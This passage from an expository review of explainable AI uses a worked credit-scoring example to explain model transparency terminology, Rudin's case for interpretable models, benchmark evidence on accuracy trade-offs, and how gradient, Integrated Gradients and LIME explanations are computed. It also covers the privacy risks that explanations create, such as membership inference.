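# Explainable AI: Concepts, Taxonomies, and the Assessment of Privacy and Transparency Risks

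## Models, training data and explanations

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of ideas and methods for making a machine-learning model's behaviour understandable to a given audience. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals use them to read scans. People whose loan or treatment depends on a model's output often want to know the reasons for it. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), the earliest AI systems were easy to follow. Neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers are much harder to follow, and by the survey's count of publications, interest in explaining them spread through the research community only from 2017.

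An explanation is anything an organisation gives out about a model's behaviour beyond the prediction itself. It might be a score for each factor, a changed example that would have received a different prediction, or a sentence of reasons. People can use it to check a decision and challenge it. But it also gives out extra information about a model built from other people's data, so making models more open can put those people's privacy at risk.

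### A lender's score

A model is a rule with adjustable numbers in it that turns an input into an output. Take an invented lender that records three features (measured properties) of each applicant: income and debt, both in thousands of euros, and years in the current job. It combines them into a score:

s = 0.05·income − 0.10·debt + 0.20·years in job − 1.0

The lender approves the loan when s ≥ 0. The four fixed numbers in the formula are the model's parameters, and the three that multiply features are its weights.

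One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2 years in the job. The score is 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.3, so the lender refuses. The lender's average customer, with an income of 40, a debt of 8 and 5 years in the job, scores 2.0 − 0.8 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.2.

A second formula turns the score into an estimated probability of repayment:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and the formula converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. The applicant's −0.3 becomes about 0.43, the average customer's 1.2 becomes about 0.77, and a score of exactly 0 becomes 0.5. This type of model is called logistic regression. It is attractive because each weight has a fixed meaning, as Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) explain in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*. One more year in the job multiplies the odds of repayment by e^0.20, or about 1.22, whatever the person's income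 and debt.

The example is simple, but it reflects current practice. Logistic regression had become the industry's default by the 1990s and remains so in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Lenders are also adopting more complex models. Schwartz and colleagues cite a European Banking Authority figure that 54% of European banks were using AI in credit scoring by November 2024.

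The lender turns the prediction of 0.43 into a decision to refuse by picking a threshold, here 0.5. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats that choice as an ethical one, because it determines how many mistakes of each kind the lender will tolerate. A lender that required a probability of 0.8 would need a score of about 1.39 and would refuse even its average customer. In practice, a service may return the probability or only the label "refused", and people call either one the prediction.

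The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score exactly equals the threshold. For this lender, it is every combination where 0.05·income − 0.10·debt + 0.20·years in job = 1.0. For people with two years in the job, the boundary is the straight line income = 12 + 2·debt. At a debt of 12, the line is at an income of 36, so the applicant, whose income is 30, falls short. More flexible models can have boundaries that curve, fold back or close around a few isolated points.

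### How a model depends on its training records

The weights come from training on a set D of past loans. Each row of D is a training record, which lists one borrower's income, debt and years in the job, and whether that borrower repaid. A computer starts with some values for the parameters, calculates p for every record, and gives each record a penalty. The penalty is −ln(p) if the borrower repaid and −ln(1 − p) if not, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a past borrower with exactly average features, p is 0.77, so the penalty is 0.26 if the loan was repaid and 1.46 if it was not. Confident mistakes therefore receive large penalties. The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this until the average stops falling. The finished model is called f_D because it depends on D, and different data would have produced a different model.

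Every record adds one term to that average. Take a record out, train again, and the parameters usually move very little, because thousands of similar borrowers pull the same way. An unusual record can matter far more. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out a measure of this from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman. For a training record i with features x_i and recorded label y_i, which may be wrong, the memorisation score is

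mem(i) = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, training on D] − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, training on D without i]

The score uses probabilities because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Their example is a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A model trained with the picture can learn to answer "chair", but a model trained without it would not, so the score is high and the model has memorised the picture. For a correctly labelled, ordinary cat, the two probabilities would be nearly equal, because the model can learn the same thing from the other cat pictures.

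The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, wrote in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models usually contain no records that can be singled out, but that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and can in some cases be extracted. Models differ in how much they can retain. A model with four parameters fitted to thousands of loans can hold very little about any one borrower, though with only a dozen loans, one unusual case could visibly shift the weights. A network with millions of parameters can hold far more.

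That space is one cause of overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training records closely but does worse on new ones. The usual sign is a gap between its accuracy on the training data and on test data kept out of training. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The smaller network, with about 770,000 parameters, labelled 99.97% of its training pictures and 87.91% of the test pictures correctly. The larger one, with about 11 million parameters, had a wider gap, with 99.26% and 82.79%.

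An overfitted model behaves differently on records from its training set than on other records. In membership inference, an outsider uses this difference to guess whether a given record was in the training set. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) compares more than 1,000 models and reports that these guesses succeed more often as the gap between training and test accuracy widens. Khalil and colleagues found that some records stay exposed even in models that generalise well, often the outliers of their class, such as noisy or hard-to-classify pictures. Triantafillou and colleagues note that some theorists consider a degree of memorisation necessary for learning at all, so it may be impossible to remove this exposure through training without losing accuracy on rare cases.

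### From prediction to explanation

A prediction service takes an input x and returns an output o(x), which for the applicant is "refused" or 0.43. An explanation is a second output. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations, write it in a general form:

e(x) = φ(f_D, x; R)

Here φ is the explanation method, f_D is the trained model, and x is the input whose prediction the method explains. R is anything else the method uses, such as a set of reference customers, some of the training records, the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes as each feature changes), or a program that generates altered examples.

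R is easy to overlook, but changing it can change the explanation even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose the lender explains the refusal by comparing the applicant with its average customer. The applicant's income is 10 lower, which lowers the score by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. The debt is 4 higher, which takes off another 0.4, and three fewer years in the job take off 0.6. Together these account for the whole drop from 1.2 to −0.3, and the leading reason is too little time in the job. Now let R be a different approved customer, with an income of 40, a debt of 6 and the same 2 years in the job as the applicant. Income still lowers the score by 0.5, but debt now lowers it by 0.6 and time in the job makes no difference, so the leading reason is debt.

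The choice of comparison group also changes the explanation in realistic models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the late payment was the largest factor. Compared with people who had passed with a more similar payment history, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, the applicant's credit use was the largest factor. US lenders have to choose a comparison group because they must state specific reasons when they turn someone down, or disclose the right to obtain them. The official interpretations of Regulation B describe comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants.

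The x in the formula is the explained record, which need not be a training record. The EDPB points out that developers often design models trained on personal data to draw conclusions about other people. In lending, the two groups can be almost separate, because a lender usually learns how a loan turned out only if it made the loan, and so has no outcome to train on for refused applicants. An existing customer who asks for a second loan may well belong to both groups. The distinction matters for privacy because an explanation may put at risk either the applicant or a borrower from years ago who doesn't know the explanation exists. Oksuz and colleagues add that the person who requests an explanation, the person it concerns and the person who misuses it can be three different people, as when someone steals a report written for a customer.

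### Who wants an explanation, and what for

A developer may want to inspect the data, an expert may ask whether a prediction fits professional knowledge, and an affected person may ask what could change the outcome. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, observes that all three requests can concern the same system.

The affected person may have either of two aims. In the first, which Freiesleben and colleagues call recourse, the applicant accepts the decision as correct and wants to know what to change, such as paying off a debt, to get a loan next time. In the second, contestation, the applicant believes the decision is wrong and wants the evidence to overturn it. If the lender had recorded two years in the job when the truth was four, the correct score would be +0.1 and the loan should have been approved. To contest the decision, the applicant needs to see the recorded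 figures more than any advice about debt. Existing explanations may serve neither aim well. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed experts a set of explanations for a bank's automated decisions, and most found them unhelpful for understanding the decision and unsuitable for judging whether it was lawful.

Domain experts, such as loan officers and doctors, have to decide whether to follow the model in a particular case. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes them using an explanation to compare the model's reasoning with their own before they accept or reject its prediction. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) rates domain experts high on knowledge of the field and low on technical knowledge, and rates developers the opposite way. Developers want to find faults and improve the model, so they need detail that is faithful to its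 workings, even if only they can understand it.

Auditors check for fairness, robustness and compliance, and rank in the middle on both kinds of knowledge. Financial regulators have wider concerns. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), lists undetected discrimination against customers, underpriced risk, and capital calculations that a bank's own staff do not understand. It also cites guidance from the international body of insurance supervisors that auditors and supervisors need more comprehensive technical information than policyholders do. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), the rigorous documentation that regulators and auditors often require may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. A single document would therefore probably not meet everyone's needs. The categories can also overlap,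 since a developer may act as an auditor during a review, as Dhar and colleagues acknowledge.

### The two-sided link to privacy

These audiences differ in how much they need to see, and so in how much an organisation reveals by answering them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues noted in 2019 that a privacy breach may go unnoticed if nobody can tell what a model has captured from its data, but that the ability of unauthorised outsiders to explain the model's inner relations may also compromise the privacy of the people in the data. The survey named "privacy awareness" as a goal of explainable AI, described it as almost forgotten, and listed only one work under it.

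In a small example of how explanations can help, Khalil and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find out why certain training pictures stayed exposed. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's answer. For the outliers, these parts tended to be irrelevant to the class. This helped the researchers understand which records needed protecting and why.

An explanation can also do harm because it is calculated from f_D, x and R, so it can carry traces of the training records, the explained person's details and the reference data. A refusal alone reveals only that the applicant's score was below zero. A letter that lists shortfalls of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 reveals three more numbers, each calculated from the lender's private weights and its customers' averages. Whether an outsider can use them is an empirical question. Oksuz and colleagues collected 25 studies in which attackers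 used explanations, and concluded that no type of explanation is unsafe in every setting. The risk depends on what the explanation exposes, how the attacker obtains it, and what the attacker wants and already knows.

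## Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Assessing the privacy risk of an explanation starts with an accurate description of the system. The usual terms are "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable", but researchers and regulators use all three inconsistently. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often claimed their models were interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reported that papers with "explainability" in the title were sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa.

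### What the words mean

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues tried to put the vocabulary in order. Their survey distinguishes five terms:

- Understandability, or intelligibility, is a model's capacity to let a person grasp what it does without an account of its internal structure.
- Comprehensibility is a learning algorithm's ability to express what it has learned in a form people can follow, such as short rules in ordinary language. Researchers usually judge it by the complexity of the model.
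- Interpretability is the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer. The survey calls it a passive characteristic, because it comes from the model's design.
- Explainability is active. It covers anything a system does to clarify how it works.
- Transparency belongs to a model that people can understand by itself.

The lender's three-feature formula is interpretable on its own. A network with millions of parameters is not, but a system that combines the network with a program that calculates reasons for the network's outputs may still be explainable.

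The survey doesn't distinguish between all five terms. For instance, it treats interpretability and transparency as near-synonyms. A workable rule is to use "interpretability" for how well people can understand a model, and "model transparency" when they can understand it well enough without a separate explanation method.

The survey bases its definition of explainability on a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear. It notes that which details count as reasons, and whether they make anything clear, depend on the listener. It therefore defines explainability as the details and reasons that a model gives a certain audience "to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". On this definition, the claim that a system is explainable is incomplete until it names the audience. For example, a table of weights might make the lender's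 model clear to its developer but not to an applicant.

The definition does not require the details to be true, so a clear but false account would meet it. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem by judging an interpretation on how well the model fits the data, how accurately the interpretation describes what the model learned, and how relevant it is to a human audience. This makes interpretability partly relative to the audience, whereas the survey treats it as a feature of the model's design.

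### A property of a model or a duty to people

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the term "transparency" differently. In its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), interpretability and explainability concern how well an organisation understands its own AI system, while transparency is its obligation to give meaningful information to the people whose data it uses. Understanding the system helps an organisation meet that obligation, but it must still inform those people.

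In the survey, transparency means model transparency, while the EDPS uses the word for legal transparency. A system can have one without the other. If the lender uses its simple formula but tells refused applicants nothing, it has model transparency without legal transparency. A hospital that uses a deep network might tell its patients a good deal about which data it uses and the consequences of the result, although nobody can follow the network's calculations.

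The EDPS does not hold to its own distinction throughout. The same guidance describes an interpretable model as one that "operates transparently", which is the model sense. Its example of a highly interpretable model is a formula for house prices:

price = 100,000 + 50·surface + 10,000·rooms + 30,000·postal code score

For a home of 80 square metres with three rooms and a postal code score of 2, this gives 100,000 + 4,000 + 30,000 + 60,000 = 194,000. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the postal code score adds more than the floor area and rooms combined, and the guidance does not explain how to calculate that score.

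The EDPS and the survey also differ on audiences. According to the EDPS, interpretability typically serves AI experts and researchers, while explainability serves end users and so calls for simpler presentation. In the survey, an explanation can be for anyone, including the developers.

### Three levels of model transparency

Lipton considers transparency at the level of the whole model, its parts, and its training procedure. A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind a prediction. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure and holds, for example, when someone can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data.

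Lipton presents simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as separate notions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nest them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. This works partly because they define algorithmic transparency more loosely, as a user's ability to follow how the model gets from input to output.

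A list of 10,000 simple rules, such as "if debt is above 20 and time in the job is under one year, refuse; otherwise go to the next rule", is decomposable because every rule is readable. At one second per rule, though, checking an applicant against all of them would take almost three hours. The survey classes rule systems of this size as not simulatable, and Lipton thinks an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A balanced decision tree with 10,000 end points reaches each decision in about 14 questions, so a loan officer could retrace a single refusal without understanding the whole tree. A list has no such shortcut, because rule 7,000 applies to an applicant only if none of the previous 6,999 did.

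A linear model with unintelligible features has the opposite problem. Suppose the lender's score were 0.8·z₁ − 0.5·z₂, where z₁ and z₂ come from another company's software. Anyone could calculate the score, but nobody at the lender could say what it meant. The model is simulatable in the arithmetic sense but not decomposable, so it is a counterexample to the nesting. Lipton adds that weights can mislead even when the features have familiar names. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

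The nesting also fails at another point, for small neural networks. The survey counts a single perceptron, a network with one unit, as simulatable, and the lender's formula has the same form as such a unit. Adding two units between the three features and the output gives a network with 11 parameters, which a patient person with a calculator could still work through. But the two middle units have no obvious meaning, and training can reach different parameters from different starting values. Even swapping the two units gives a second set of parameters with identical predictions. In Lipton's sense, this network is simulatable but not algorithmically transparent.

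The lender's original score is transparent at all three levels. An applicant who receives the formula and the result, −0.3, may still learn little without knowing that zero is the pass mark. According to the survey, logistic regression meets every level of transparency but may still need separate explanation methods, mainly visual ones, when the audience is not expert. Even the strictest level, which requires that a person can work through the model, does not guarantee an explanation for a given audience, because a loan officer can do this but many applicants cannot.

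### Rudin's argument

Some researchers want to make model transparency a requirement. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and similar bodies should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. An interpretable model has constraints that make it useful to people in its field, such as having few terms or never lowering a score as income rises.

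Rudin starts from the premise that people who make or face high-stakes decisions need an explanation that is faithful to what the model computes. She then claims that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be fully faithful. If it were, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

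Agreement with the original model is not enough either, because an imitation can reach the same answers from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

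This premise shows only that no simpler model can match a black box on every input, which an explanation of one decision does not have to do. For example, the statement that the applicant's lower income took 0.5 points off the score, compared with the average customer, is exactly true even though it omits most of the formula. Researchers have to test whether explanation methods can produce equally true statements about complex models.

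Rudin next argues that even a correct explanation may omit what people need. A heat map can show which part of a photograph a network uses without showing how the network uses it. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same picture of a dog look nearly identical. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot correct for it. It also needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error. Complexity does not cause all of these defects. Rudin believes that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, but a published formula with 130 inputs would be subject to the same typing errors.

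The last premise is that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by FICO, entrants had to build a black box and explain it. One team instead entered an interpretable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

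Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. Many different models can usually fit a finite dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, though Rudin concedes that finding it can be a very hard computational problem.

Rudin derives two possible rules from these premises. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes uses when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin grants that interpretable models take more expert effort to build, that companies can lose income by revealing them, and that too broad a ban could drive industry away from useful work.

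### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

The accuracy premise has drawn the most replies. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a review of earlier surveys, states that complex models can be more accurate when the true relationship is complex and there is enough data, covering each variable's range well. Lipton had already warned against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy institutions that distrust new methods. For example, using a simple model because doctors trust it might lead to worse health for patients.

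Much of the evidence concerns generalised additive models. For the lender, one would have the form

s = c + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years in job)

where training can bend each f into whatever curve fits the data. Anyone can plot the three curves and read off the effect of each feature, so the model is decomposable, though few people could run it in their heads. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues of seven such models with five black boxes on 20 datasets, which challenged the supposed trade-off. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found no consistent winner. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more predictors.

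Since then, the competition has become stronger. Tabular foundation models are large networks, mostly pretrained on artificial tables, that read the labelled rows of a new table and predict the labels of the remaining rows without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores of 99 entries on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that rates methods on the Elo scale used in chess. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that can also include terms for pairs of features, scores 1,254 at its best. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, scores 1,400, and the leading foundation model scores 1,957. By the usual Elo formula, the EBM would lose to CatBoost on about 70% of datasets and to the leading foundation model on about 98%. The EBM is now about 700 points behind the leader, compared with 277 points behind a leading neural network in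 the standings published in *TabArena* (2025).

Elo ratings show how often one method wins but not by how much. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, report average accuracy on four collections of classification datasets:

| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
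| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| CatBoost | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TICL³ (their model) | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |

The EBM is at most 2 points behind CatBoost, and it is slightly ahead on BeyondArena. It trails the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points, while logistic regression, which lenders use by default, trails it by 5.9 to 10.8. Eisenberg and colleagues capped the training data at 1,600 rows, so their results may understate how much complex models gain from large datasets. Averages over unrelated datasets are also a poor guide to results for any particular lender, whose features may suit a simple formula very well.

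TICL³ fits a separate linear formula for each prediction and trails the foundation model by only 1.1 points on average. But it uses the foundation model to choose which training records to fit and what values to aim for, and its explanation covers neither step. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with a weight of zero in the final formula may still have influenced the prediction. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an even smaller gap, at most 0.12 points against a matched black box on 55 datasets, for a method that predicts with explicit weights on training examples. However, a network computes the representation behind those weights. Both methods therefore allow inspection of the last step but not of most of the computation before it.

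So the size of the trade-off depends on how much of the model a person has to understand, and there is no common scale for measuring this. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and sorted them by Lipton's levels, with decision trees as simulatable and EBMs as decomposable. It concluded that interpretability cannot be compared objectively across such different kinds of model. It did measure training time, which was significantly longer for methods that search explicitly for the sparsest model.

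Rudin's claim that a trade-off is not *necessary* still holds, but the broader expectation that an interpretable model will usually match the best available one looks much weaker than it did in 2018. Rudin suggested measuring the Rashomon set from the accuracy of boosted decision trees, the family to which CatBoost belongs, and EBMs often fall within a point or two of that. If foundation models set the standard, fewer simple models qualify, and a ban that applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well would prohibit fewer black boxes. The reporting rule would remain just as useful, because a court or a bank's customers would still learn that the opaque model is, say, two points better and could argue about whether that gain is worth having.

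Benchmarks also don't test Rudin's point that reading a model can help people correct the data. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, Rudin found that the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Performance improved more when people read the models, noticed errors in the data and corrected them.

### When one sense stands in for another

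Suppose the lender publishes its scoring formula and its risk assessment records the system as "transparent". The model is transparent to those who can read the formula, but an applicant still does not know which figures the lender entered, so cannot discover that it recorded two years in the job instead of four. Publication may not satisfy the law either. *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) reports that the EU's Court of Justice, in its *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment of February 2025, excluded the mathematical formula from what a person must receive, because it is too technical for a layperson. The lender has then disclosed every weight to anyone who wants to copy the model without explaining any decision, and its assessment overlooks that disclosure while counting a benefit that applicants did not get.

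An assessor can also confuse interpretability with public access. COMPAS may be simple enough to understand, but outsiders cannot inspect it. A company can also release a network with billions of parameters that nobody understands. Its low interpretability offers little protection, because an attacker can run calculations on the parameters without understanding them. An assessment therefore needs to record separately who can see the model and who could understand it.

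An explainable system does not guarantee that anyone receives a usable explanation. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes an experiment in which developers had to explain a medical model to its end users under a written policy. None of the explanations fully complied. Some developers supplied arrays of pixel values or unlabelled charts of feature scores, and many effectively wrote documentation for other engineers, using terms such as "confusion matrix". Stricter enforcement did not make the language plainer. An assessment that checked only whether an explanation existed would have missed these problems.

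A readable explanation can still be false. Metikoš argues that EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one, although different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same model. The organisation that made the decision also chooses what to explain, and it has an interest in avoiding blame. Metikoš worries that a clear and agreeable explanation will persuade people to drop complaints they should pursue.

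## Kinds of explanation and how each is computed

A lender that wants to explain a refusal has dozens of methods to choose from. Some score each feature, some find a changed application that would have succeeded, and others point to past borrowers. These methods need different access to the model and reveal different information, so anyone assessing the risk has to know what the chosen method calculates.

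### The main axes

An explanation can be built into a model, as in the lender's formula, or produced post-hoc by a separate procedure applied to the finished model. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) merged the terms of more than 50 surveys and added two types between built-in and post-hoc. A blended model combines a readable part with an unreadable one, for example by using logical rules to constrain a neural network's outputs. A self-explaining model produces an explanation as an extra output, such as a sentence beside each image label.

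Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction or a group of similar ones, and a global explanation covers the whole model. "Your debt took 0.4 points off your score" is local, while "each extra thousand euros of debt takes off 0.1 points" is global. Researchers can also combine many local explanations into a global one. For example, SpRAy, which Schwalbe and Finzel describe, groups the heat maps for many images to find unintended patterns that a network relies on.

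Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Model-agnostic methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same program can explain a formula, a collection of decision trees or a neural network. Model-specific methods use the model's internals or work only for certain designs. Gradients, for example, are of little use for decision trees, whose output jumps at certain values and is flat everywhere else. Schwalbe and Finzel also recognise a hybrid type, which uses some of a network's intermediate results without needing its full design.

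Explanations also differ in the form of their output. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, lists numeric, visual, textual, structured and example-based explanations, as well as interactive tools for exploring a model. It lists technical approaches separately, which makes sense because the lender can print the same three scores as a table, a chart or a sentence.

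### Six classes that overlap

Not every classification keeps these axes apart. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sort post-hoc methods into six classes:

| Class | What its methods do | What defines the class | Nearest place in Schwalbe and Finzel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Generate words or symbols that describe the model's behaviour | Form | Presentation |
| Visual | Draw the model's behaviour | Form | Presentation |
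| Local | Explain the model for part of the range of inputs | Scope | Locality |
| Example | Pick out data examples that relate to a result | Content | Output type |
| Simplification | Build a simpler model that imitates the original | Method | Surrogate models |
| Feature relevance | Score each feature's effect on the output | Content | Output type |

Suppose the lender sends the applicant a letter with a bar chart of the three shortfalls, −0.5, −0.4 and −0.6, and a sentence underneath. The chart is a visual explanation and the sentence is a text explanation. Both are local and report feature relevance. If the lender got the numbers by fitting a small imitation model around the applicant, the letter is also an explanation by simplification. If the lender also includes the details of a similar customer who got a loan, the letter belongs to all six classes, because it also explains by example.

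Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sort techniques first by the author's intention, then by method and then by type of data. This helps readers classify papers, but it can separate two papers that propose the same calculation with different intentions.

Schwalbe and Finzel avoid most of the overlap by giving each method a value on every axis. LIME, for instance, is post-hoc, model-agnostic and local, and its output is feature importance. They also add axes that the six classes lack, such as whether the user can correct the system and what the explanation is about: the model's processing, its inner representations, its development during training, its uncertainty or its data. Some categories are still hard to separate. They call LIME a corner case because it approximates the decision boundary as well as scoring features, and they use "surrogate" for any helper model because full imitations are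 often hard to tell from partial ones.

The merged taxonomy includes privacy as a check that the explanation omits or anonymises sensitive details such as names. The lender's three scores would pass this check because they contain no names. The check does not cover what a recipient could calculate from the scores, which depends on the explanation method.

### Input gradients

The simplest feature attribution is the gradient. For a model output f and an input x, the score of feature i is

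φᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient's entry for feature i is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes and the others stay the same. For the lender's score, the gradient is (0.05, −0.10, 0.20), which are the three weights. Every applicant gets the same numbers, because a linear formula has the same slope everywhere. If the lender explains the probability p instead, each number is multiplied by p(1 − p). For the refused applicant, that factor is about 0.24 and the gradient is (0.012, −0.024, 0.049).

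Time in the job has the largest gradient only because the lender counts it in years. In months, its gradient would be 0.20/12, or about 0.017, the smallest of the three. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value removes the effect of units. The applicant's products are 1.5 for income, −1.2 for debt and 0.4 for time in the job. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) observe in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that anyone who knows the input can still recover the gradient from the product.

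The owner of a neural network can use its parameters to calculate a gradient in one backward pass. An outsider who can only request scores has to estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time, which takes at least one extra query per feature. A service that returns gradients saves outsiders this work. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a single gradient of a linear model contains every weight. An applicant who also knows the score of −0.3 can then work out the constant, −1.0, and has the entire model.

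### Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so it can be zero for a feature that determined the result. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

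Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property the paper calls completeness.

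The gradient of the lender's score is constant, so with the average customer as the baseline, the attributions are the same three shortfalls as before: −0.5 for income, −0.4 for debt and −0.6 for time in the job, a total of −1.5. For the probability, the slope varies along the path, and the attributions are −0.11, −0.09 and −0.14, which add up to the drop from 0.77 to 0.43.

A program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, so it needs a differentiable model and access to its gradients. It also needs a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one for which the model's score is near zero, such as a black picture for an image network, but loans have no equally obvious choice. In the lender's model, each attribution is a feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline. If the lender also publishes its averages, the applicant can divide the income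 attribution of −0.5 by the income difference of −10 to recover the weight of 0.05.

Several related methods use the gradient in other ways. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. Grad-CAM takes the activation maps of a late layer in an image network, weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, and adds them up into a coarse heat map. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides its value among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant. Researchers disagree about how to classify SmoothGrad. Shokri and colleagues count it as perturbation-based because it runs the model on altered inputs, while *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) counts it as gradient-based.

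### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, to work on any model without looking inside it. It fits a simple model g to the behaviour of f around one input by minimising

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

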